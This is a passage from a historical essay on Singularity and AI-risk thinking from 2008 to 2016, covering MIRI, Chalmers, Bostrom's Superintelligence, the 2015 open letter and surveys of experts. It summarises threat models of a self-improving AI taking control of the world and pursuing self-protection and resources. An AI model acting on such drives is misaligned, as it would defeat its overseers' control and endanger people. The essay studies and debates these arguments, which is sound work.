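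In December 2009, the men's magazine GQ ran the line "Now Things Get Really Freaky" under a picture of the singer Rihanna. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* later called TIME's cover the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* condensed Grossman's TIME article into its five most extreme predictions.

### "The rapture of the geeks"

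By then the comparison with religion was familiar. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, had devoted most of its June 2008 issue to the Singularity, including a final article by Vinge. In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette wrote that people in every culture have yearned to escape death, and that many believers in the Singularity expect to do it by uploading their minds to computers.

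Zorpette mocked the believers, but he also distrusted their timing. They always seemed to predict their breakthroughs within a period "so conveniently short" that they might benefit. He thought a conscious machine 400 years from now would be just as remarkable, but it would be no use to anyone alive today. Kurzweil's life fits this suspicion. His father died of heart disease at 58. In 2011 Kurzweil was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day to survive until the Singularity, and he hoped to bring his father back.

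The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the comparison more systematically in "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article that he later expanded into a book. He found the main features of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil: deep dissatisfaction with the present world, the belief that a perfect world will soon replace it, and the promise that the saved will live there in new bodies.

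People have often expected a new world within their own lifetimes, and it has not come. Together, the two critics' points give outsiders reason to suspect that hope has influenced the dates when a forecast closely matches this pattern and the forecaster badly wants it to be true.

Kurzweil's wishes are a reason to check his calculations, but they do not show that his forecast is false. Whether his calculations are right depends on facts about computers and brains. Readers who cannot check the calculations have more reason to discount his word.

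Kurzweil estimated that new machines would match all human brains combined in the early 2030s, when he would be in his eighties. He could have called that the Singularity, but he chose a date when he would be in his late nineties. This counts against the suspicion that he picked a date he could live to see.

The criticism is also much stronger against immortality than against an intelligence explosion. Good's five steps do not include eternal life, and Joy and Vinge feared what they predicted. Zorpette himself called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and thought that machine consciousness was a matter of time. By Zorpette's account, Horgan argued in the same issue that forecasters underestimate how intricate the brain is, which is an objection to their predicted dates. Critics have since applied the religious label to people who do not expect a paradise. *AI Risk Skepticism*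 (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "crypto-religious" among many insults used against those who warn that AI could be dangerous.

### Nordmann on extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity*, published in the same issue, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) attacked the curve. He began by denying that technological change had sped up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers improve, and although men had walked on the moon, it was "with little to come of it".

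Even if progress had accelerated, he argued, that did not justify extending the trend indefinitely. Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it, and they had never denied that it would reach physical limits. Believers in the Singularity applied the same curve to medicine and brain science, where no industry was planning and spending to meet it.

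His best example is the brain–computer interface. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. If the rate had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have reached about 1.4 million bits a minute by then, or some 180,000 letters, which is far faster than anyone can think. The enthusiasts ignored the great concentration that each bit demanded, which was what limited the speed. Removing that limit would take a much better understanding of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain, which faster chips do not provide.

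The part about his grandmother is the weakest. Commenters under the article listed many inventions since the 1950s, and the result depends on how much weight one gives to a pacemaker or a search engine. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are largely of this kind, and depend more on philosophical views of technological change than on facts about the machines.

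The argument about limits is much stronger, and Kurzweil's fourth step does not rebut it, because a trend that has survived four changes of technology can still fail at the fifth. But the argument about limits does not refute Good's argument. One commenter pointed out that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and that Nordmann had not discussed the real question of whether anyone could build a self-improving AI.

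### The AAAI panel

AI researchers took up that question in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. He co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden, and its description of the study cites Good and Vinge. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

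One group reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and public fears of losing control of machines. The others dealt with nearer-term problems, such as criminal uses of AI, and with ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), named Kurzweil as the leading utopian and reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel was equally sceptical of a coming singularity and of any large-scale loss of control. It suggested that scientists should tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why.

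The interim report contains little explanation. It says AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which was a fair reason to doubt early dates, but it gives no argument about whether self-improvement would run away. It also gives no vote or probabilities, so readers can't tell how many members disagreed. At least one member, David McAllester, did. He chaired the group that examined the intelligence explosion, and the blog post *The Singularity* (2009) reports him saying that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, possibly within a couple of decades.

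Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to estimate how likely the different versions were. Some later readers made the report sound more dismissive than it was. Yampolskiy, for example, cites it when describing people who reject any concern about AI risk. The Times had made the opposite mistake in July 2009, with a front-page story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

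In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that panel members had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because computer vision was finally starting to work. Horvitz, too, signed one of the warnings to governments in 2026.

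## The Singularity Institute, 2000–2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, more than eight years before the AAAI panel met in 2009. The small non-profit worked on the intelligence explosion. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

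In April 2001 the institute became a tax-exempt charity, and Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity", which Vinge and Kurzweil had only predicted. The institute would design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI to surpass humans.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" when he was 17. In those years he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so the sooner somebody built one, the better. Between 2000 and 2003 he decided this was a mistake. A machine can get much better at achieving its goals without its goals changing, and intelligence alone would not make it care about people.

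Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) partway through this change. He already treated benevolence as something designers would have to build in, and he warned that an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's.

Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion, but he no longer expected it to turn out well by default. He had earlier seen its speed as a reason to hurry, but now saw it as a reason for caution, because if the first self-improving machine could have almost any goals, a fast explosion would leave nobody time to correct them.

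The official mission changed more slowly. From 2007 the institute aimed at "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI, and in 2010 it added the goal of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technologies. Even the 2013 version, which put research and advice first, allowed for building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". In practice the institute built very little. It cancelled Flare, its programming language for AI, in 2003, and its main products were papers, essays and conferences.

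### Who paid

Individual donors funded the institute, and the Atkinses were its most important early backers. In December 2005 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, offered to match donations up to $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisers two months later.

Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI*, reviewed the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 because he was thinking of donating. He expected to find many small donors but found a few large ones. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Reinhart ended up recommending the institute, but the figures come from its filings.

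Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn, Evans and the Thiel Foundation among the donors who have each given at least $500,000, though these totals include gifts made after 2013.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives these figures from the later filings:

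| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Donations | Programme income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $756,002 | $158,891 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $664,211 | $282,134 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 |

The institute had little money and weak financial safeguards. Its revenue in 2010 equalled the fees of about 37 students on Singularity University's $25,000 course. In 2009 a former contractor stole $118,803, nearly a fifth of what the institute spent in 2010. An intern discovered the theft, and the institute made her its chief compliance officer.

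### The Singularity Summits

Most of the programme income came from the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute founded with Thiel and Kurzweil in 2006. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationship between people and computers, hosted the first one. Admission was free, and the sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund and Kurzweil's website. Like NASA in 1993, Stanford lent its name without endorsing the forecast. The Symbolic Systems Program's associate director noted in the press release that some people thought the Singularity unlikely or even dangerous. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the release to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*.

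Tickets to the 2007 Summit, in San Francisco, cost $50 for two days, including lunches. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars to attend and that the institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience. About 600 people came, so ticket sales brought in at most about $30,000. Reinhart puts the event's cost at $101,577.

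Two years later, more than 800 people attended the Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). The Summit first made a surplus in 2010. In its plan for 2011, the Singularity Institute welcomed both the profit and the chance to reach more people. Programme income supplied 30% of its revenue that year.

As the audience grew, the programme moved away from the intelligence explosion. The 2012 talks listed in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* include one by the psychologist Steven Pinker on the history of violence and one by the science writer Carl Zimmer on viruses.

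The Summit probably mattered mainly for the people it brought together. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its early investors.

The organisers also gave critics a good deal of time. In 2006 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said the idea seemed wild but it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to examine it. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event". Kurzweil debated Glenn Zorpette and John Horgan in 2008, a few months after both criticised the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum. Dennis Bray, the biologist whose objection Time reported, spoke in 2010, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke in 2012 on AI's difficulty with meaning.

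Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, made one of the more specific objections in 2007. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reports Norvig's argument that world economic output had grown by a steady 1.6% a year for a century and that life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil answered that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures don't capture improvements in products. Bailey thought the second point excellent. But the first narrows Kurzweil's claim considerably, because he had earlier applied his law to technology in general.

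### How reporters covered them

Bailey, writing for the libertarian magazine Reason, explained the ideas more carefully than most reporters did, despite the joke about pets in his headline. He reported Yudkowsky's distinction between three schools of thought: Vinge's limit on prediction, Kurzweil's accelerating change and Good's intelligence explosion. He also described Stephen Omohundro's argument that almost any self-improving AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources. He quoted Peter Voss, the head of an AI company, who said that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five. Bailey did not question this forecast, which had failed by 2017. He ended by urging readers to support the institute's efforts to build friendly AI first.

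The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism, was much less impressed. Its reporter found most of the first day's talks dry and many barely relevant to the Singularity. When Kurzweil responded to the other speakers that evening, The New Atlantis compared him to a king who comes down after the play to pass judgement, and complained that he ran twenty minutes over. But the reporter called the philosopher David Chalmers's talk by far the best of the day because it addressed whether the Singularity would happen.

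Forbes's coverage of the same weekend was more amused than analytical, and it called the speakers "soothsayers". The institute claims on its own page to have had a front-page article in Time in 2010, but Time's cover story on Kurzweil appeared in February 2011. By January 2015 Harper's was focusing on the people around the institute, whom its headline called "the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". Bailey explained the argument most fully, although he was also the reporter most inclined to support the cause.

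### Chalmers's paper

Chalmers turned his 2009 talk into "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which the Journal of Consciousness Studies published in 2010. He complained that academics had largely ignored the subject, and he rebuilt Good's argument in steps that they could examine. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as humans, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

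1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he was making a much weaker claim about dates than Kurzweil. He noted that an intelligence explosion could be prevented by several things, including disasters, deliberate restraint and a lack of interest in building such machines.

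The third step depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human makers and each generation improves on the last by 10%. After 73 generations, the machines are about a thousand times more intelligent than those makers, if intelligence can be measured like that. But if each gain is half the previous one, so that 10% is followed by 5% and then 2.5%, the machines level off at about 21% above human level.

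Chalmers's paper grew out of a talk at a conference that charged $498 for a ticket. He did not prove the proportionality thesis, and he discussed diminishing returns as a possible obstacle. The paper therefore does not close the gap in Good's fourth step, but it specifies what someone would have to establish to close it. The journal later published 26 responses and a reply from Chalmers, which was more attention than academic philosophers had given any earlier version of the forecast.

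### One project or a whole economy

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson returned to the question Hanson had raised on the Extropians' list ten years earlier. They argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog Hanson had started in 2006. Yudkowsky's essays there, and later on his own site LessWrong, attracted the network of readers now known as the rationalist community.

Both men expected machines to become more intelligent than people and thought that growth could then become extremely fast. They disagreed about whether one project could leave the rest of the world far behind.

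Yudkowsky thought that an AI that rewrote its own code might go from unremarkable to unstoppable in weeks or even hours, and that the project that built it might be small. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, and evolution produced the difference by its usual slow process, yet only humans have gone to the moon. He took this as a sign that modest improvements in the design of a mind can have enormous effects. He also thought that such an AI could redesign the system that did the designing, which neither evolution nor human culture had ever done.

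Hanson replied that people should look first at the closest precedents for an intelligence explosion. Farming and then industry each multiplied the growth rate of the human economy many times. A similar jump might make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. But no single town or firm took over the world in either case, because others copied the new methods, bought the products or hired the workers. Hanson thought that a capable mind would consist of a great many useful pieces, and that AI projects would trade these pieces as firms trade parts.

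Yudkowsky's scenario needs an advance that others cannot copy or buy in time. In a hypothetical case, a project starts with one-thousandth of the capability of the rest of the world and doubles its capability every month, while everybody else doubles theirs once a year. The project catches up with all of them together in about eleven months. But if a rival can copy every advance three months later, the project is never more than eight times ahead of that rival.

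Hanson had the better historical evidence, and AI has so far developed as he expected, with several large companies staying close to one another in capability. Yudkowsky could answer that farmers and factory owners were still ordinary humans, and that his prediction concerns what happens after a machine starts to redesign itself. This is fair, but it makes his case hard to test in advance. His comparison of chimpanzees and humans is also a single example, so it is risky to infer from it how much a better design would help an AI.

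### Ninety-five predictions

The institute refused to give a year for an intelligence explosion, and research by people close to it suggested that this was wise. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala, who worked with the Singularity Institute, published "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" in 2012, and Armstrong presented the work at that year's Summit.

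"How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. To compare these, Armstrong and Sotala reduced each dated forecast to a single year. They used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median for a group of experts. This made the forecasts easy to plot but discarded their uncertainty. Somebody who expected AI between 2020 and 2100 was counted as predicting 2060, the same as somebody who was sure of 2060.

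More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing, which supports Charles Platt's old complaint that the predicted date keeps receding. This pattern probably reflects how far ahead people like to predict more than it reflects the progress of AI. But the forecasts did not support Zorpette's suspicion that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes.

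Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, for example by appealing to expert authority, not whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The study is still good evidence that people have predicted human-level AI badly, but it does not show that experts predict it no better than non-experts.

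### Karnofsky's critique

The most thorough outside review of the institute came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. Readers had asked GiveWell several times whether they should give to the institute (*Singularity Summit*, 2010). Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. The staff said they were trying to place papers with academics, partly to improve the institute's prestige, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011). He then corresponded with Tallinn, after a phone call with Tallinn and Dario Amodei, the future head of the AI company Anthropic.

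In May 2012 Karnofsky published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, whose readers included the institute's supporters. He advised people not to donate to the institute. Yudkowsky answered his technical objections in June, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, answered most of the others in July.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a "Friendly" AI might be extremely dangerous. If programmers told a very powerful machine to pursue a goal as far as possible, any error in the goal could be catastrophic, and a mathematical proof would not help if it rested on a wrong assumption. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted proofs because an AI might rewrite itself a great many times, not because he expected them to guarantee a good result. Even a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a thousand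 steps. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not answer Karnofsky's objection, because the goal the AI preserves through those rewrites could itself be wrong.

Karnofsky also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it shows the driver the best route but doesn't drive the car. An agent, by contrast, carries out its own plans. He suggested that people might be able to build very intelligent tools and never need a Friendly agent. Yudkowsky replied that a driver can easily judge a route, but nobody could check every consequence of a plan to cure cancer or run an economy. He argued that the machine would have to select which consequences to report, and that doing this well would require an accurate model of what people care about, which was the original problem.

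Yudkowsky was right that advice can be dangerous, although a person who reads a plan before acting on it can still reject it. The more practical difficulty is that companies have since turned tools that answered questions into programs that act, because customers wanted the work done.

Karnofsky also argued that the institute's usefulness depended on a long chain of assumptions. Somebody would have to build a powerful agent, it would have to pull ahead of everything else quickly, the institute's theory of friendliness would have to be correct, and the builders would have to use that theory. If each of these four had a 60% chance, the chance of all four would be about 13%. This was a strong argument against the institute's plan but a much weaker one against its warning, because AI could go badly in many ways that do not involve the institute's theory.

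Karnofsky then criticised the organisation itself. He found its public arguments weak, its endorsements unimpressive and its staff too confident of their own rationality, given how little they had achieved. He thought they had few ways of finding out whether their work was any good, and he could not see how much of it served their mission. He also mentioned the theft. Muehlhauser accepted much of this but said the institute had improved. In a comment that Timelines Wiki quotes, he admitted that when he arrived as an intern in 2011 he had felt uncomfortable asking for donations, because he could see the place from the inside "and it wasn't pretty".

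Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument because nobody could say whether such a small effect would be good or bad, and the institute's work might even increase the danger. The institute's leaders did not defend the argument either. They said the chance of disaster was not tiny, which returned the dispute to the forecast.

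The institute's supporters took the criticism well. LessWrong readers gave Karnofsky's essay 323 points and Muehlhauser's reply 71, according to the tallies under Reinhart's article. Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's essay only the second attempt at informed criticism of the institute, after his own debate with Hanson. Karnofsky had never called the risk imaginary, and he later led Open Philanthropy, which became one of the institute's largest donors.

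### A new name

In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. Some supporters were glad that the institute could now concentrate on research, while others worried that the Summit would lose its focus on long-term risks. The institute received $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, some of which may have been payment for the Summit.

The institute then dropped the word "singularity" as well, renaming itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Timelines Wiki dates the change to 2012 in its overview but to 30 January 2013 in its detailed entries. The later date is almost certainly right, because the institute's announcement has that date and MIRI says it used the old name until February 2013. In its first year under the new name, MIRI earned almost nothing from events, but donations rose by nearly a third.

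## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and the 2015 open letter

The Singularity Institute had tried for years to interest academics in the intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had mixed with the Extropians in the 1990s, had much more success from inside a university. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It belonged to the philosophy faculty and to the Oxford Martin School, which the computing author James Martin had endowed. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, lists a grant of about €2 million that the European Research Council gave Bostrom in 2015. Other academics review applicants for these grants, so the award reflected well on Bostrom as a scholar, although it did not mean that the reviewers shared his views on machines.

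Oxford gave Bostrom colleagues, a professor's title and a publisher, whereas NASA had only invited Vinge to give one talk. In 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, after a long administrative dispute in which the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money.

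### The takeoff argument

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014, and it became a New York Times bestseller. Its central argument runs roughly like this:

1. Once machines reach human level, the takeoff to superintelligence will probably last somewhere between minutes and a few years.
2. One project would then be so far ahead of its rivals that its machine could take control of the world.
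3. A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.
5. So unless its designers have worked out beforehand how to give it the right goals, the result could be human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Omohundro had already made most of these points. Bostrom added a careful treatment of speed, on which much of the rest depends.

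Bostrom's model of takeoff is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, meaning the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. For a simple example, suppose that the system does all of its own design work, that its effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles, and that the first doubling takes a year. What happens next depends on the resistance:

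| When intelligence doubles, resistance | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 6 months | 3 months | just under 2 years |
| stays the same | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| doubles | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

Bostrom's own illustration assumes that a system's resistance to improvement halves each time its intelligence doubles. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown about a thousandfold (ten doublings) by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a system that initially does half the design work itself, with outsiders doing the rest.

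Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complained that Bostrom had supplied no units for any of these quantities and had overlooked the possibility that resistance rises with intelligence. If a system finds the easy improvements first and has to search longer for each later one, growth could be merely linear, as in the bottom row of the table. Benthall then looked at prediction, a skill that any superintelligence would need. A program can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. After that it needs better chips or better data, which it cannot get by rewriting itself. This is a good argument against a program becoming superintelligent in isolation, but a much weaker one against a company that can buy chips and collect data. Benthall did not call it decisive.

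Bostrom gave several reasons why resistance to further improvement might be low around human level. A machine that could read might absorb the entire Library of Congress. Its owners could run it on more hardware. Programmers might also have everything in place except a single insight.

Not all readers sympathetic to the subject were convinced. In *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of the chapter on the website LessWrong, one reader called the case for a faster takeoff weak. The reader argued that a project can gain only once from extra reading and extra hardware, and that its developers would probably have used up those gains on the way to human level. The argument therefore had to rest on an enormous increase in effort, and the reader thought Bostrom had not shown that one project's effort would come to rival the rest of the world's. The objection about reading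 has held up well, since companies trained language models on much of the public internet long before those models could do most human jobs.

### Hawking, Musk and Gates

The warnings reached the public mostly through people who were famous for other work. In April 2014, three months before Bostrom's book came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell published a short article warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The Independent's version appeared under a headline about *Transcendence*, a new film in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer.

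In October Elon Musk, the head of the electric-car maker Tesla, said that his guess at humanity's biggest existential threat would probably be AI. The Washington Post's headline quoted another of his remarks, that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The following month Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told questioners on Reddit that he expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". He thought their intelligence would become a concern a few decades after that.

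Gates and Musk had both made fortunes from technology, so nobody could easily call them hostile to it. But neither did research on AI, and Hawking was a cosmologist. The three men's statements suggest that the idea had spread among prominent people, but they are very little evidence that it was correct. Gates also expected AI to advance much more slowly than in a takeoff of days or months.

### The letter and the headlines

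Tegmark, Tallinn and three others had founded the Future of Life Institute in spring 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers and people worried about AI discussed which research would make the technology beneficial. The organisers circulated an open letter there, and Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed it.

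The letter was mild; according to Pueyo, its signatories described research on "how to make AI systems robust and beneficial" as important and timely. An accompanying document on research priorities came closer to Bostrom's subject. It discussed the chance that people would some day build systems that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks, and included the statement that "few would argue with great confidence that the probability is negligible". This statement concerns whether such systems will arrive, and gives no date or takeoff speed.

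A researcher who expected superintelligence in 300 years could therefore sign the 2015 letter, and so could one who cared only about the safety of self-driving cars. This breadth helped attract many distinguished signatories, but it also makes the list weak evidence of how many of them expected an intelligence explosion. The institute's 2023 letter, which called for a pause, was far more demanding.

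Some newspapers gave more frightening accounts. The Daily Mail told readers that Hawking and Musk had signed a letter warning of a robot uprising. A few days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Forbes ran the sober headline "Why Elon Musk spent $10 million to keep artificial intelligence friendly", but the article's web address still contains the words "fight Skynet", probably from an earlier version. Skynet is the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and such stories often included pictures of the films' metal skeletons.

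The pictures misled readers about the argument as well as the letter. A month before the conference, two advocates of research on AI risk had tried to correct the impression in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They feared that a machine might wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else, not that it would suddenly "wake up" and want to kill people. They also expected human-level AI later than AI scientists usually did, but wanted research to start early because it might take decades.

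The press was only partly to blame. Musk invited the headline by talking of demons, and Hawking had said that AI might end the human race, but editors attached those statements to a letter that contained neither.

Musk's $10 million donation was nearly six times MIRI's revenue in 2013. The Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million of it to 37 projects in the first round. For the first time, researchers at ordinary universities could get substantial grants for work on AI safety without joining an organisation founded to prepare for the Singularity.

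### Two surveys, two headlines

Bostrom wanted to know what AI researchers expected, so he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the full results. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that the press was exaggerating the danger and that Bostrom had relied on poor data. In March 2016 he had the AAAI, the professional association behind the 2009 panel, send one question to its fellows, researchers with a long record of important work.

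| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 549, in four groups | 193 AAAI fellows |
| Replies | 170 (31%) | 80 (41%) |
| Event to date | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
| Form of the date | A year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | One of four periods |
| Question about harm | Yes | No |

Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level AI" because they thought it would provoke resistance. The median answers were a 10% chance of such machines by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. These medians exclude anyone who ticked "never", as 28 of the 170 respondents did for the 90% chance. Including them could only make the 2075 date later.

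The next question was how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once human-level AI existed. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Every takeoff that Bostrom called fast, and many that he called moderate, would fit within two years, so his own survey gave little support to his view of takeoff. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31%.

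The results depended heavily on who answered. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted in Oxford on artificial general intelligence and its risks. Most of them believed that the field should aim at general intelligence. They put the chance of superintelligence following general intelligence within thirty years at 90%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%. The 29 who replied from among the hundred most-cited AI researchers put these chances at 50% and 8%.

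Sceptics may also have been less willing to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to settle whether the sample was biased.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of Etzioni's 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, while 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never". Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as outside the foreseeable future, which covered 92.5% of the answers. MIT Technology Review published his article in September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

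In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and was annoyed that Etzioni took this to mean he saw no danger. He and Dafoe suggested that Etzioni could equally have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date, and that Bostrom himself thought the survey medians put too little weight on late ones.

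A researcher could have supported both headlines without changing her views. She might give human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050 and superintelligence an even chance of following within thirty years, with an 8% chance that it ends in catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom could count her among the experts who see a serious risk. In Etzioni's survey, she would have to choose "more than 25 years" from the four options, because she could not record a small chance of an earlier date.

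Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because an 8% chance of catastrophe is a good reason to worry even if it is forty years away. But they overstated their case in two places. They wrote that more than half of the respondents among the most-cited researchers saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, without mentioning that only 29 people in that group had replied. They also called the two surveys entirely consistent, although a quarter of Etzioni's fellows answered "never" and only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents denied that human-level AI would ever become as likely as not. Part of that gap probably comes from the wording, because Etzioni used a definition of superintelligence that required a machine to beat the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

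An older poll shows how much a demanding definition can matter. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. Of 123 people, 41% said never and another 41% said in more than fifty years. The audience included students and differed from the samples in later polls, so the wording can't explain the whole difference in results. Later surveys of experts used much larger samples and tested the effect of wording directly.

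In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that people should judge statements about AI risk by data, and he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

### Official answers and overpopulation on Mars

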